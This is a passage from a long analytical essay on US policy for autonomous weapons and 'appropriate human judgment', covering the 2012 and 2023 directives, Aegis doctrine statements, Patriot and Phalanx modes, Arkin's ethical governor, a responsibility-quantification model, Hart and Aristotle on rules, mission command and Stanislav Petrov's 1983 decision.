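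The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is oddly wider than the one for defending crewed ships. The exemption for crewed ships requires the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming, which seems to be what justifies it. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such requirement, even though no American lives are at stake on board.

Exempt weapons depend on the ordinary reviews, and the Pentagon has been shortening some of those. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 in which he asked lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum does not change the rules for using these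 weapons. It covers counter-drone equipment of every kind, and an operator-supervised gun that protects a base from drones would fall under both the memorandum and the exemption.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

On the day the newer text came out, the department's own news service published *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, in which Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". That is true of the central sentence, in which only "shall" became "will", but much of the text around it differs from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

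| Matter | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Local defence of crewed platforms and bases, never with people as targets | Materiel targets only, but also networked defence and defence of uncrewed vehicles |
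| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No express rule on repeating senior review | New reviews if the change is substantial |
| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must show that it is fast enough |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception stated |

The limit on area and the test of reprogramming make the 2023 text stricter. They also make it easier to exercise judgment in advance, because a commander who knows where a weapon can go has fewer situations to foresee, and a service that can reprogram it quickly has less need to foresee them all. Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" may make the text more realistic rather than weaker, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool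 it.

Dropping the rule on lost communications weakened the directive less than it seems. The 2012 version required that a drone with a semi-autonomous weapon be unable to start choosing its own targets when its radio link failed. The 2023 version removed that requirement, but a drone designed to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior review. Reviewers would then decide whether to allow what the 2012 version prohibited for this class of weapon.

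The waiver did become easier to get. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary can excuse a weapon from senior review. The 2012 text listed the three reviewers together as the people who could request this, while the 2023 text lets any one of four officials do so. The 2023 text also dropped the ban on waiving the legal review. It separately requires the military services to review the legality of every weapon they buy or modify, so a weapon with a waiver may still have had a legal review.

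The drafters also removed the word "human" in several places, so that "human operator input" became "operator input". This doesn't change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment", though it defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state". The omission is deliberate. In its 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

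No single level would fit every case. If a person had to approve each shot, the ship in the strait could not use its automatic mode against the faster missile. If a person only had to switch the weapon on, a drone could hunt aircraft over a city for a week with nobody watching. American allies use similarly loose wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional writing, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

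Critics reply that the word "appropriate" is too elastic to rule anything out, and ICRAC's 2018 complaint about "brush-stroke terms" covered it. The objection has force because the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. In principle, a weapon could pass review even if the last human decision came weeks before it fired, provided that the reviewers thought this appropriate and the weapon stayed within its limits.

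Vague standards can become clearer with use. Courts have applied the duty to drive at a reasonable speed to so many accidents that drivers know roughly what it means. Senior review could clarify "appropriate" in the same way, but only if other people could see the results. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. The reviewers may have built up consistent precedents, but outsiders have little way to know whether they have, or whether a weapon has ever failed a review because it left people too little to decide.

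The department could define "appropriate" and remain flexible by writing down different levels of judgment for different weapons. It has begun to do this in the exemptions, which spare a ship's missile defence from senior review if an operator supervises it. A longer list might, for example, require a person to confirm each crewed aircraft unless the defending ship is already under attack. Tan likewise wants the Pentagon to tighten its definitions without replacing the whole framework. The list would have gaps, as any list of hostile intent does, but reviewers could apply the general standard to cases it didn't cover.

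### The new version ordered in 2026

The directive's wording may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that.

By 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, news and web searches had found no new version. The department may have finished one without announcing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the military's plans for a new headquarters to bring its scattered drone efforts together by October 2027, but does not mention a new directive. The next version's requirements for human judgment are therefore unknown.

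The presidential memorandum gives some hints about the updated directive, but it never uses the phrase "human judgment". It calls for the directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is a different requirement. An automatic weapon that fires under a general's standing order respects the chain of command even if nobody has thought about the target. The memorandum also calls for systems that are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, and robust, which includes performing well "outside intended operating conditions". If engineers could achieve it, such robustness would help in situations the commander did not foresee, but it would also mean relying more on the machine's own performance in those situations.

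Another of the memorandum's aims is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". This worried Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He also feared that an enemy who understood a hastily fielded weapon might trick it into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Such an enemy would look for a situation the rule-writers had missed and deliberately create it.

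### Targeting doctrine and the GAO survey

The directive covers how the Pentagon designs, approves and uses weapons, while the department's targeting doctrine covers how commanders choose what to attack. The department approved a new edition of that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new edition anticipates that AI will start actions itself and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to deal with them, but does not supply any. The directive can hardly supply them either, since its main standard is deliberately ambiguous.

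The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced new targeting tools in June, he promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", which the directive has never required. Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. A Phalanx gun in its automatic mode does both, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic weapons. The directive applies to autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI.

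There is a little evidence about how closely developers follow the department's policies on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of responsible AI at the Pentagon. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by that February. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. NPR's account of the answers, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, includes these:

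- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

Ten of 378 projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole department. Some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about later monitoring. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memorandum from a formal instruction. The survey did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09, and some of the ten projects may not be weapons.

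The two overlap, though, because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for putting its principles into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to resolve problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but KJZZ reports that it had carried out neither by 22 October.

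The three answers about monitoring matter most for advance judgment. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the reviewers must confirm that monitoring is in place. If any of those three projects is such a weapon, somebody will have to answer the monitoring question before it enters service. If it is exempt from senior review, the service that owns it must still arrange monitoring, in coordination with the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's director of operational testing, but the three senior reviewers do not have to confirm this before the weapon enters service.

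## How orders become machine settings

After a weapon has passed its reviews, somebody still has to set the conditions under which it will fire. On a warship that job falls largely to the crew, who turn the orders they sail with into conditions that software can test. Suppose the orders for the passage through the strait are essentially to keep weapons tight, defend the ship against missile attack, and not fire over the neutral coast. A radar measures range, bearing, height and speed, and a separate device records whether an object has answered the friendly-aircraft interrogation, but no sensor measures "missile attack". Somebody has to restate the order in terms of what the sensors record, which takes a good deal of judgment.

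### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis is the combat system that links the radars, computers and missiles of many US Navy warships. Its crews restate orders as "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that the captain approves. (Elsewhere in the armed forces, "doctrine" means published guidance on how to fight.) The "if" half can refer to a track's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its reply to the interrogation. The "then" half can range from labeling the track to launching a missile at it.

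The Navy's specification for ships' combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to explain how people enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". One volume must also describe what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, to help a ship's officers develop their own doctrine.

Officers can only write conditions about things the system records. They can raise a speed threshold from 250 to 300 metres per second, but they cannot add "unless the pilot seems lost", because the system has no measure of that. Engineers decided years earlier what the system would record. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. That is about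 right for the kinds of data a threshold can apply to, but too strong for the thresholds themselves, which a crew can change.

Crews can test a doctrine statement without risk. Scharre's *Army of None* mentions testing Aegis doctrine with the FIS key turned to red so that nothing can launch. The software runs against real tracks, and officers see which ones it would have fired at. Turning the key to red in combat stops the firing.

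This kind of test is good at catching a statement that matches the wrong tracks, but less good at showing what the system does after it fires. The book compares it with trading firms' tests of their software on live market data with trading disabled. It describes how, in 2012, new software at one such firm, Knight Capital, split large orders into small ones but failed to register that the small ones had gone through, so it kept sending them. The software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $460 million. A dry run might never expose that fault, because no trades go through while trading is disabled. A ship's crew has the same difficulty in checking whether the system would notice that its first interceptor had already destroyed the target.

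### What the operator can still do

According to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, computers in an ordinary Aegis engagement merge the sensor data into a single track and operators select a weapon. A statement that fires automatically removes the operators' step. Armed Forces Journal's *appropriate autonomy* explains that Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, have fully autonomous modes because a salvo of missiles can be more than people can handle. Work's paper for CNAS adds that crews can quickly return both systems to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

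In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot missile system, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode, so the modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. An attentive operator with a minute to look at the screen could reach the same decision in both modes, but an operator with three seconds will often have done nothing by the time the system acts.

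One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and in a nuclear war its users would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for a person to approve each step. The crews were therefore relying on settings that engineers had chosen for nuclear war, including a tolerance for mistakes that nobody had set with a war like the one against Iraq in mind.

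Hawley mainly objects that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. A doctrine statement allows finer control because it can make firing automatic for one kind of track and leave the rest to people. Commanders in Iraq in 2003 improvised an extra control point for Patriot by keeping launchers on standby, but this did not prevent a second shootdown of a friendly aircraft. Hawley also warns that a system is in effect fully automatic, whatever its setting, if its crew lacks the training to question it.

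The Phalanx gun is simpler than either. It selects targets based on whether an object is closing, how fast, and whether its course could bring it into the ship. It does not check for a reply from a transponder, the radio set that answers the interrogation. In manual mode, the gun finds and tracks a target but waits for an operator to fire. In automatic mode, it fires by itself. The crew exercises nearly all of its judgment in choosing the mode, so a crew expecting a friendly helicopter has to consider the gun's mode before the helicopter arrives.

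### Three tracks through one statement

Here is an invented doctrine statement for the strait: fire automatically on any inbound air track that is faster than 250 metres per second, below 100 metres, within 30 km and without a friendly transponder reply.

Even "inbound" has to be defined. If it means heading within five degrees of the direction to the ship, it covers anything 30 km away that would pass within about 2.6 km of the ship. A missile aimed at a tanker 5 km to one side would be about nine degrees off and would not count as inbound. If the captain's orders include protecting the tanker, the statement omits that part of them. Widening the angle to 15 degrees would cover the tanker but would also include more aircraft that were only passing by.

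The table shows how the statement applies to three tracks. The distances at first sight come from the horizon formula for a radar 16 metres above the water.

| Condition | Sea-skimming missile | Friendly jet, transponder failed | Slow attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300) | Yes (260) | No (50) |
| Below 100 m | Yes (4) | Yes (80) | Yes (60) |
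| Within 30 km | At once: first seen at 25 km | About 90 seconds after first sight at 53 km | About 6 minutes after first sight at 48 km |
| No friendly reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |

The statement gets the missile right. Its author judged that for an object moving like this, firing late is worse than firing wrongly, and that judgment reaches the missile intact. But the statement also gives up time that the crew could have used. On the allowances used earlier for detection, identification and launch, a missile seen at 25 km and flying at $v$ metres per second leaves

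$$t = \frac{22{,}000}{v} - 23$$

seconds for a decision. That is about 50 seconds at 300 metres per second, and the software uses none of them. A captain who wanted the operator to decide whenever there were at least 20 seconds to do it in would set the threshold near 510 metres per second, and might lower it if several missiles seemed likely to arrive together. The number 250 looks like a description of missiles, but it also determines when people stop taking part.

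The problem case is the jet flying home low to stay under enemy radar, with its transponder knocked out by the same damage that forced it to return. A missing reply is not the positive identification that weapons tight requires, but the statement triggers anyway. In the airspace it covers, the statement applies a rule much closer to weapons free. Whoever wrote it could argue that speed, height and course together amount to positive identification, because friendly aircraft almost never fly that way. That may be reasonable, but it changes the order, and the commander who set the status ought to know about it.

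Someone at a console would have had a minute and a half before the jet came within 30 km. They could have checked which aircraft were due back, tried an emergency radio frequency, or noticed that the track was following the strike's outbound route. The statement includes none of these checks. Officers can partly protect the jet beforehand by telling pilots to climb above 100 metres or slow down if their transponder fails. This works only if the pilot got the message and the damaged aircraft can still climb, and an enemy who learned the thresholds could use them too.

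The drone is too slow to meet the speed test, so the software does nothing, even though nobody has judged the drone harmless. Whoever wrote the statement probably left out slow objects because they give people time to respond. This drone needs 16 minutes to reach the ship from the horizon and 10 minutes from the 30 km line, though a small drone may not show up on radar until much later. The extra time helps only if somebody is watching the screen and knows that the statement ignores slow objects. A crew that has watched the automatic mode catch one missile after another may assume there is no threat when it does not react, which is the automation bias that Schwarz warned about.

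### Why hostile intent is hard to code

The statement treats the missile and the jet alike because it tests how they move. Under the SROE, hostile intent is what matters before an attack begins, and movement is only part of the evidence for it.

A Navy training scenario, *The Detect-to-Engage Sequence*, puts the reader on watch in a cruiser about 300 nautical miles off the coast of the fictional Nation Q. Q and the United States have suspended diplomatic relations, and Q's ruler has threatened to annex smaller neighbours. The battle group commander has set the warning status to yellow, meaning hostilities are probable. As one of Q's attack aircraft nears cruise missile launch range, its radar stops sweeping and begins to track a single target. The officer on watch concludes that under the ROE in force the aircraft has shown hostile intent.

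Software could detect the change in the radar sooner than the officer. But the change counts as hostile intent only because of what came before it. An ally's aircraft might do the same thing in an exercise, and Q's aircraft might have done it a year earlier as crude intimidation.

A programmer could deal with part of this by adding a condition that the warning status must be yellow. A person would then judge the politics, and the software would detect the act. This division of work seems sensible, and may be the best that a coded rule can do. However, "yellow" reduces the political situation, as the commander last understood it, to one word. If Q's ruler backs down overnight, the software will keep treating hostilities as probable until someone changes the setting.

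Another obstacle is that some evidence does not exist until somebody looks for it. A commander who is unsure about an aircraft can call it on the radio, alter the ship's course or send a fighter to look, and see how the pilot reacts. A statement that tests only the existing track misses this evidence. Engineers could automate the radio call and program the system to fire only if the aircraft failed to turn away. But a pilot with a broken radio might also fail to turn away, as might the lost or distressed crews on the SROE's list, and their tracks may be indistinguishable from an attacker's.

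### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more ambitious way of coding the rules. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within limits.

The governor uses two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of war and rule out, for example, an attack on a protected building. Obligations come from the ROE and the mission, and specify what the robot should attack. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches for a weapon and aim point that would keep expected civilian harm within bounds, and withholds fire if it cannot find them.

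Arkin argued that such a robot might eventually behave better than soldiers do. It would feel no fear or anger and would not have to shoot first to save itself, so it could wait until it was surer of a target.

Sceptics, including Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped to found ICRAC, object mainly that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, so a governor would apply its rules correctly to false information. In the case of the friendly jet, the ship's governor would certainly include a prohibition on firing at friendly forces. But the jet has not answered the interrogation, so the system does not list it as friendly and the prohibition never applies. Adding more legal rules would not help, because the governor would still lack the information that the jet is friendly.

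The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A governor can easily compare two numbers, but someone has to supply them. Lawyers and commanders disagree about how much a destroyed radar is worth in civilian lives, and an engineer who picks a figure does not settle that disagreement.

The design also suits attack better than defence. Withholding fire in doubtful cases is a good default for a robot that hunts vehicles, because it can usually come back later. A ship that holds fire with a missile 25 km away may be lost. The governor's default would protect the friendly jet only if the crew were willing to accept that risk with every doubtful track.

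### Rules that software can check

A less ambitious use of machine-readable rules is to check them before anyone goes to sea. ROE can be written in a formal vocabulary, called an ontology, that defines terms such as "track", "area" and "engage" and how they relate. Software can then search the rules for gaps and contradictions.

The invented statement has a gap of this kind. The order for the strait had three parts, and the statement omits the third, about the neutral coast. A missile from that shore could meet every condition, and the ship might then intercept it over neutral territory. A formal check could find the overlap between "within 30 km" and the forbidden area and send the statement back to its author, but only a person with authority over the rules could resolve the conflict. The author could permit a launch only if the predicted interception point lies over water, or ask the regional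 commander whether the restriction was meant to apply when the ship itself is under attack, given that no mission order can take away the right of self-defence.

Restating the captain's order as a doctrine statement settles what counts as a missile attack before the engagement. A language model could instead take the order as written, along with the flight schedule and the radio log, and might even identify the silent jet as flying the route home, but what counts as an attack would then be left to the model during the engagement. A captain can read a doctrine statement and work out what it will do with each of the three tracks, but cannot do that with a language model. Trials on thousands of simulated tracks could show how often the model's output matched the judgment of experienced officers. A high score would be useful, but the captain would still be approving a record of performance rather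 than a rule.

Using the model in port would fit the argument for advance judgment better. It could read the orders and the draft statement together and list cases the draft handles badly, such as a failed transponder or a missile aimed at the tanker. Officers would have days to check the list, and they would lose only the time it took to reject a bad suggestion.

### How much of the outcome belongs to the operator

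If the settings do most of the work, it would be useful to know how much is left for the person at the console. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure it. They ask how well an outsider who knew only the software's output could predict whether the weapon would fire. In the simplest version, $Y$ is the software's classification of an object, as a target or not, and $Z$ is the outcome, which is that the weapon engages it or does not. The operator's share of responsibility is

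$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The operator's share is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the outcome. The share is a measure of causal influence, not blame.

Suppose a system meets 100 objects and classifies 20 of them as targets. The operator stops two of those 20 launches and never fires at the other 80. The ship therefore engages 18 of the 100 objects, and the entropy of an 18 per cent chance is 0.680 bits. Once the outsider knows the classification, they are uncertain only about the 20 supposed targets, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of being engaged. That leaves $0.2 \times 0.469 = 0.094$ bits. The operator's share of the entropy is $0.094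 / 0.680$, or about 14 per cent.

Douer and Meyer worked through a fuller case in which a fifth of all objects are real targets and the operator has some evidence that the software lacks. Once the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, and at more than three times as good it was close to zero. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how reliable the software is, and such a person mostly defers to it. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not in itself give that human a meaningful role.

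The operator's share rises when the operator and the software's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With software three times as good as the operator, the share was under 10 per cent if both used similar thresholds, and between 40 and 50 per cent if the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. A busy operator may therefore be a sign that the settings reflect somebody else's priorities, so captains have good reason to examine closely any thresholds they did not choose.

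The formula measures how much the operator's choices change the outcome, whether or not they improve it, so a high share does not mean good judgment. If the operator in the first example tossed a coin to decide whether to stop each launch, the ship would engage about 10 objects in 100, and the operator's share would rise from 14 to 43 per cent.

The model also leaves out time, as its inventors acknowledge. It can give the same score to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only stop it, because both have the same information and the final say. That is true when the operator has a minute to decide. In the strait, where the operator has three seconds, the share could be very different for a system that waits for approval than for one that fires by default.

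The other 86 per cent in the first example includes the thresholds that engineers and officers chose, so it cannot be attributed to the machine alone. An operator can have a low score whether that earlier work was careful or careless. The model also assumes that the mix of objects and the performance of both operator and software stay the same, so a share calculated from months of routine patrols may be a poor guide to the first day something unfamiliar appears on the screen.

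## Situations the rule-writer did not foresee

The third premise of the argument for advance judgment is that a rule-writer can foresee the features of later cases that matter. The writer of the invented doctrine statement for the strait did not foresee the friendly jet with the broken transponder. A more careful writer might have, but it is harder to say whether any amount of care would be enough. Legal philosophers have worked on this question for much longer than weapons engineers have, because legislators also write rules for cases they will never see.

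### Ignorance of fact and unsettled aims

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. He observes that everyone would apply the rule to a car, but nobody can be sure whether it covers roller skates. General words have both clear and doubtful cases, which Hart calls their open texture. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they use general words too.

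Better drafting might further reduce the number of unclear cases. But Hart argues that nobody should even hope for a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance, because its author would always work under two handicaps.

One reason rules fail to cover a situation is that their writers do not know every fact in advance. If the world had a limited number of features, and people knew them all and every way they could combine, a legislator could provide for everything. Suppose a commander sends a loitering missile to search a valley for rocket launchers for three hours, and the two governments announce a ceasefire after ninety minutes. The commander would clearly have wanted the missile to stop, but nobody raised the question beforehand because nobody knew a ceasefire was coming. The missile's target library describes launchers but does not record whether the war is still on.

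The other handicap is what Hart calls indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles from the park decided that peace and quiet was worth the loss of cars and buses, but not whether it was worth the loss of a child's electric toy car, because that question never came up. Now suppose a rule forbids firing on ambulances, and an enemy machine-gunner uses a moving ambulance full of wounded men as cover while he shoots. The rule's author wanted to spare the wounded and also wanted soldiers to be able to defend themselves, but may never have decided what to do when those aims conflict. Under the law of war, medical vehicles can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for hostile acts, usually only after a warning, but someone still has to weigh the patients against the soldiers under fire.

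Better forecasting would have closed the gap in the rules about the ceasefire. It would help with the ambulance only if it led the rule-writer to make a choice that people find hard even when they know the facts.

A rule-writer can make a rule that always gives an answer by picking some features of the clear cases and treating them as necessary and sufficient, whatever else may be true. Hart calls this formalism and regards it as a vice because it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". The doctrine statement for the strait works this way. "Faster than 250 metres per second" has no borderline cases, so the software always returns an answer. Whether the jet is attacking is still in doubt, but the system cannot represent that doubt.

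Hart thought people could anticipate the future better in some fields than in others, and that fixed rules work where one feature matters so much that few other circumstances would change anyone's mind. His simplest example is killing, which the law can forbid with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence. A rule that simple does not work in war, where killing is often lawful and its lawfulness depends on details that a peacetime prohibition can mostly ignore, such as who the person is and whether they are still fighting. A fixed rule can work for an incoming missile, because almost no other fact about it would persuade a captain to let it hit the ship. Hart's account therefore supports the third premise for missiles and weakens it for most targets that have people in or near them.

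### Correcting a rule where it fails

Aristotle had noticed the same problem more than two thousand years earlier. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains that laws have to be general, even on matters where no general statement is quite correct. A legislator lays down what holds in most cases, knowing there will be exceptions. Aristotle attributes these exceptions to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the legislator. When one arises, he thinks it right to correct the law as the legislator would "if he were present". He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that some Greek masons bent to fit the outline of each stone. In the *Rhetoric*, which appears in *The Complete Aristotle*, he gives the example of weapons, saying that a lifetime would be too short to list all the kinds and sizes that can wound somebody.

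Surrender is a situation that calls for equity. Suppose the United States has declared an enemy navy hostile, and a gun in automatic mode will fire at any fast attack boat of a listed class that comes within 5 km. One boat drifts into range with its engines off and its crew on deck with their hands up. It fits the rule, but the law of war forbids firing. A sailor at the gun would hold fire, as the officer who wrote the rule would have ordered on the spot, and would not think that officer had been careless. An engineer could add raised hands to the software's list of exceptions, if the gun's cameras were good enough, but crews also surrender by radio, by lowering a flag or by jumping into the sea.

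On Aristotle's account, the rule-writer would have given a definite answer about the surrendering crew, and the sailor only has to work out what it was, whereas on Hart's there may be no answer about the ambulance until somebody chooses one. A defender of advance judgment can fairly claim that the sailor is still carrying out the rule-writer's judgment, though only because the sailor understood its purpose. The soldier facing the ambulance has to supply some judgment of their own.

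### Orders written for people who interpret them

Commanders have always written ROE for a second person, who knows what the orders are for and can recognise an absurd result. The rules were never meant to work without that person's judgment, so giving them to a machine changes more than who carries them out.

A weapons-free order permits a crew to fire but does not require it to. An automatic doctrine statement turns that permission into an instruction, and the system fires every time its conditions are met. An engineer could translate every word of the order correctly and still leave out the crew's freedom to decline a permitted shot, because that freedom is not written in the order.

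The US Army's theory of command, called mission command, relies on this kind of reader. The 2012 edition of the Army's doctrine defines it as using orders to enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. In the edition that replaced it, *Mission Command* (2019), the intent is meant to help subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned", as quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022).

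The doctrine treats failed plans as normal. *Mission Command*, a summary by the military publisher The Lightning Press, notes that the enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, or units may use up supplies at a rate nobody predicted. Subordinates often understand the battle better than their superiors, so they should decide how to handle events the plan did not address.

In a hypothetical case, a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon, and the stated intent is to get a supply convoy across the river. At ten o'clock a flood carries the bridge away, and the convoy turns towards a ford 4 km upstream. The radio is dead. Staying put would obey the order but leave the convoy unprotected, so under mission command the right decision is to move to the ford. A machine instructed to guard a set of coordinates would stay where the bridge had been.

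From the Green Notebook advises officers to fit their intent into five or six lines. It can be that short because subordinates already know the unit's mission, the commander's earlier decisions, and the commander's general approach. Engineers who put only those lines into software would leave out most of the context that makes them useful.

Mission command has limits in doctrine and in practice. Subordinates are supposed to exercise disciplined initiative, so they may not attack something the ROE put off limits merely because doing so would serve the commander's purpose. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, who led the Army's training command, admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) argues that units given the same inputs can practise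 it very well or very badly, depending on how much their members trust one another. A commander therefore cannot count on every subordinate to correct a failed order, but having some who will is still a real advantage over a fixed doctrine statement, which cannot correct one.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

The most famous case of an officer declining to follow a machine's conclusion comes from the Soviet Union, whose forces were not known for encouraging initiative. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. A siren sounded, and the computer reported that one missile had left the United States, then four more. The warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike", and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

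Petrov said in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that his job was to register missile strikes and report them to the Soviet leadership, and that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readouts. No rule limited how long he could think, but everybody on duty knew that each second of delay left the leadership less time. Going by the readouts alone, he should have confirmed an attack.

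He also had several reasons to doubt the alert. Other specialists watching the American missile fields had detected nothing, although the protocol treated them only as a support service. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that the satellites' visual picture did not confirm a launch, that Petrov did not expect a surprise attack, and that he thought a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles. The system had formally entered service only the previous December, and false alarms were known to happen. It also bothered Petrov that the supposed missile had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, because he was not sure that was possible.

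Petrov later said he still put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) reports that he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. At even odds, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse, and Petrov thought confirming a false attack would be worse. He made that judgment himself, although the protocol had told him to go by the readouts.

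Stanislav Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction in the missile-warning system. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. Investigators found that the system had misread sunlight reflected from clouds as the flare of rockets. Its designers had built in more than two dozen checks but had not provided for such reflections.

Petrov may not have disobeyed anyone. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions, but in Podvig's account the crew checked the equipment and the duty officer gave the higher command centre his assessment, which sounds like a normal part of the job. His superiors reprimanded him only for mistakes in the logbook. He seems to have departed from the requirement to rely on the computer, but not from any duty to report.

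Popular accounts also exaggerate how much depended on Petrov. According to Podvig, the alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain of command automatically, and officers higher up would probably have recognised it as false. At most, Soviet leaders might have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before sending the order itself. Chatham House credits Petrov with preventing a possible preliminary command. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig says that nobody would have launched anything because of that alarm.

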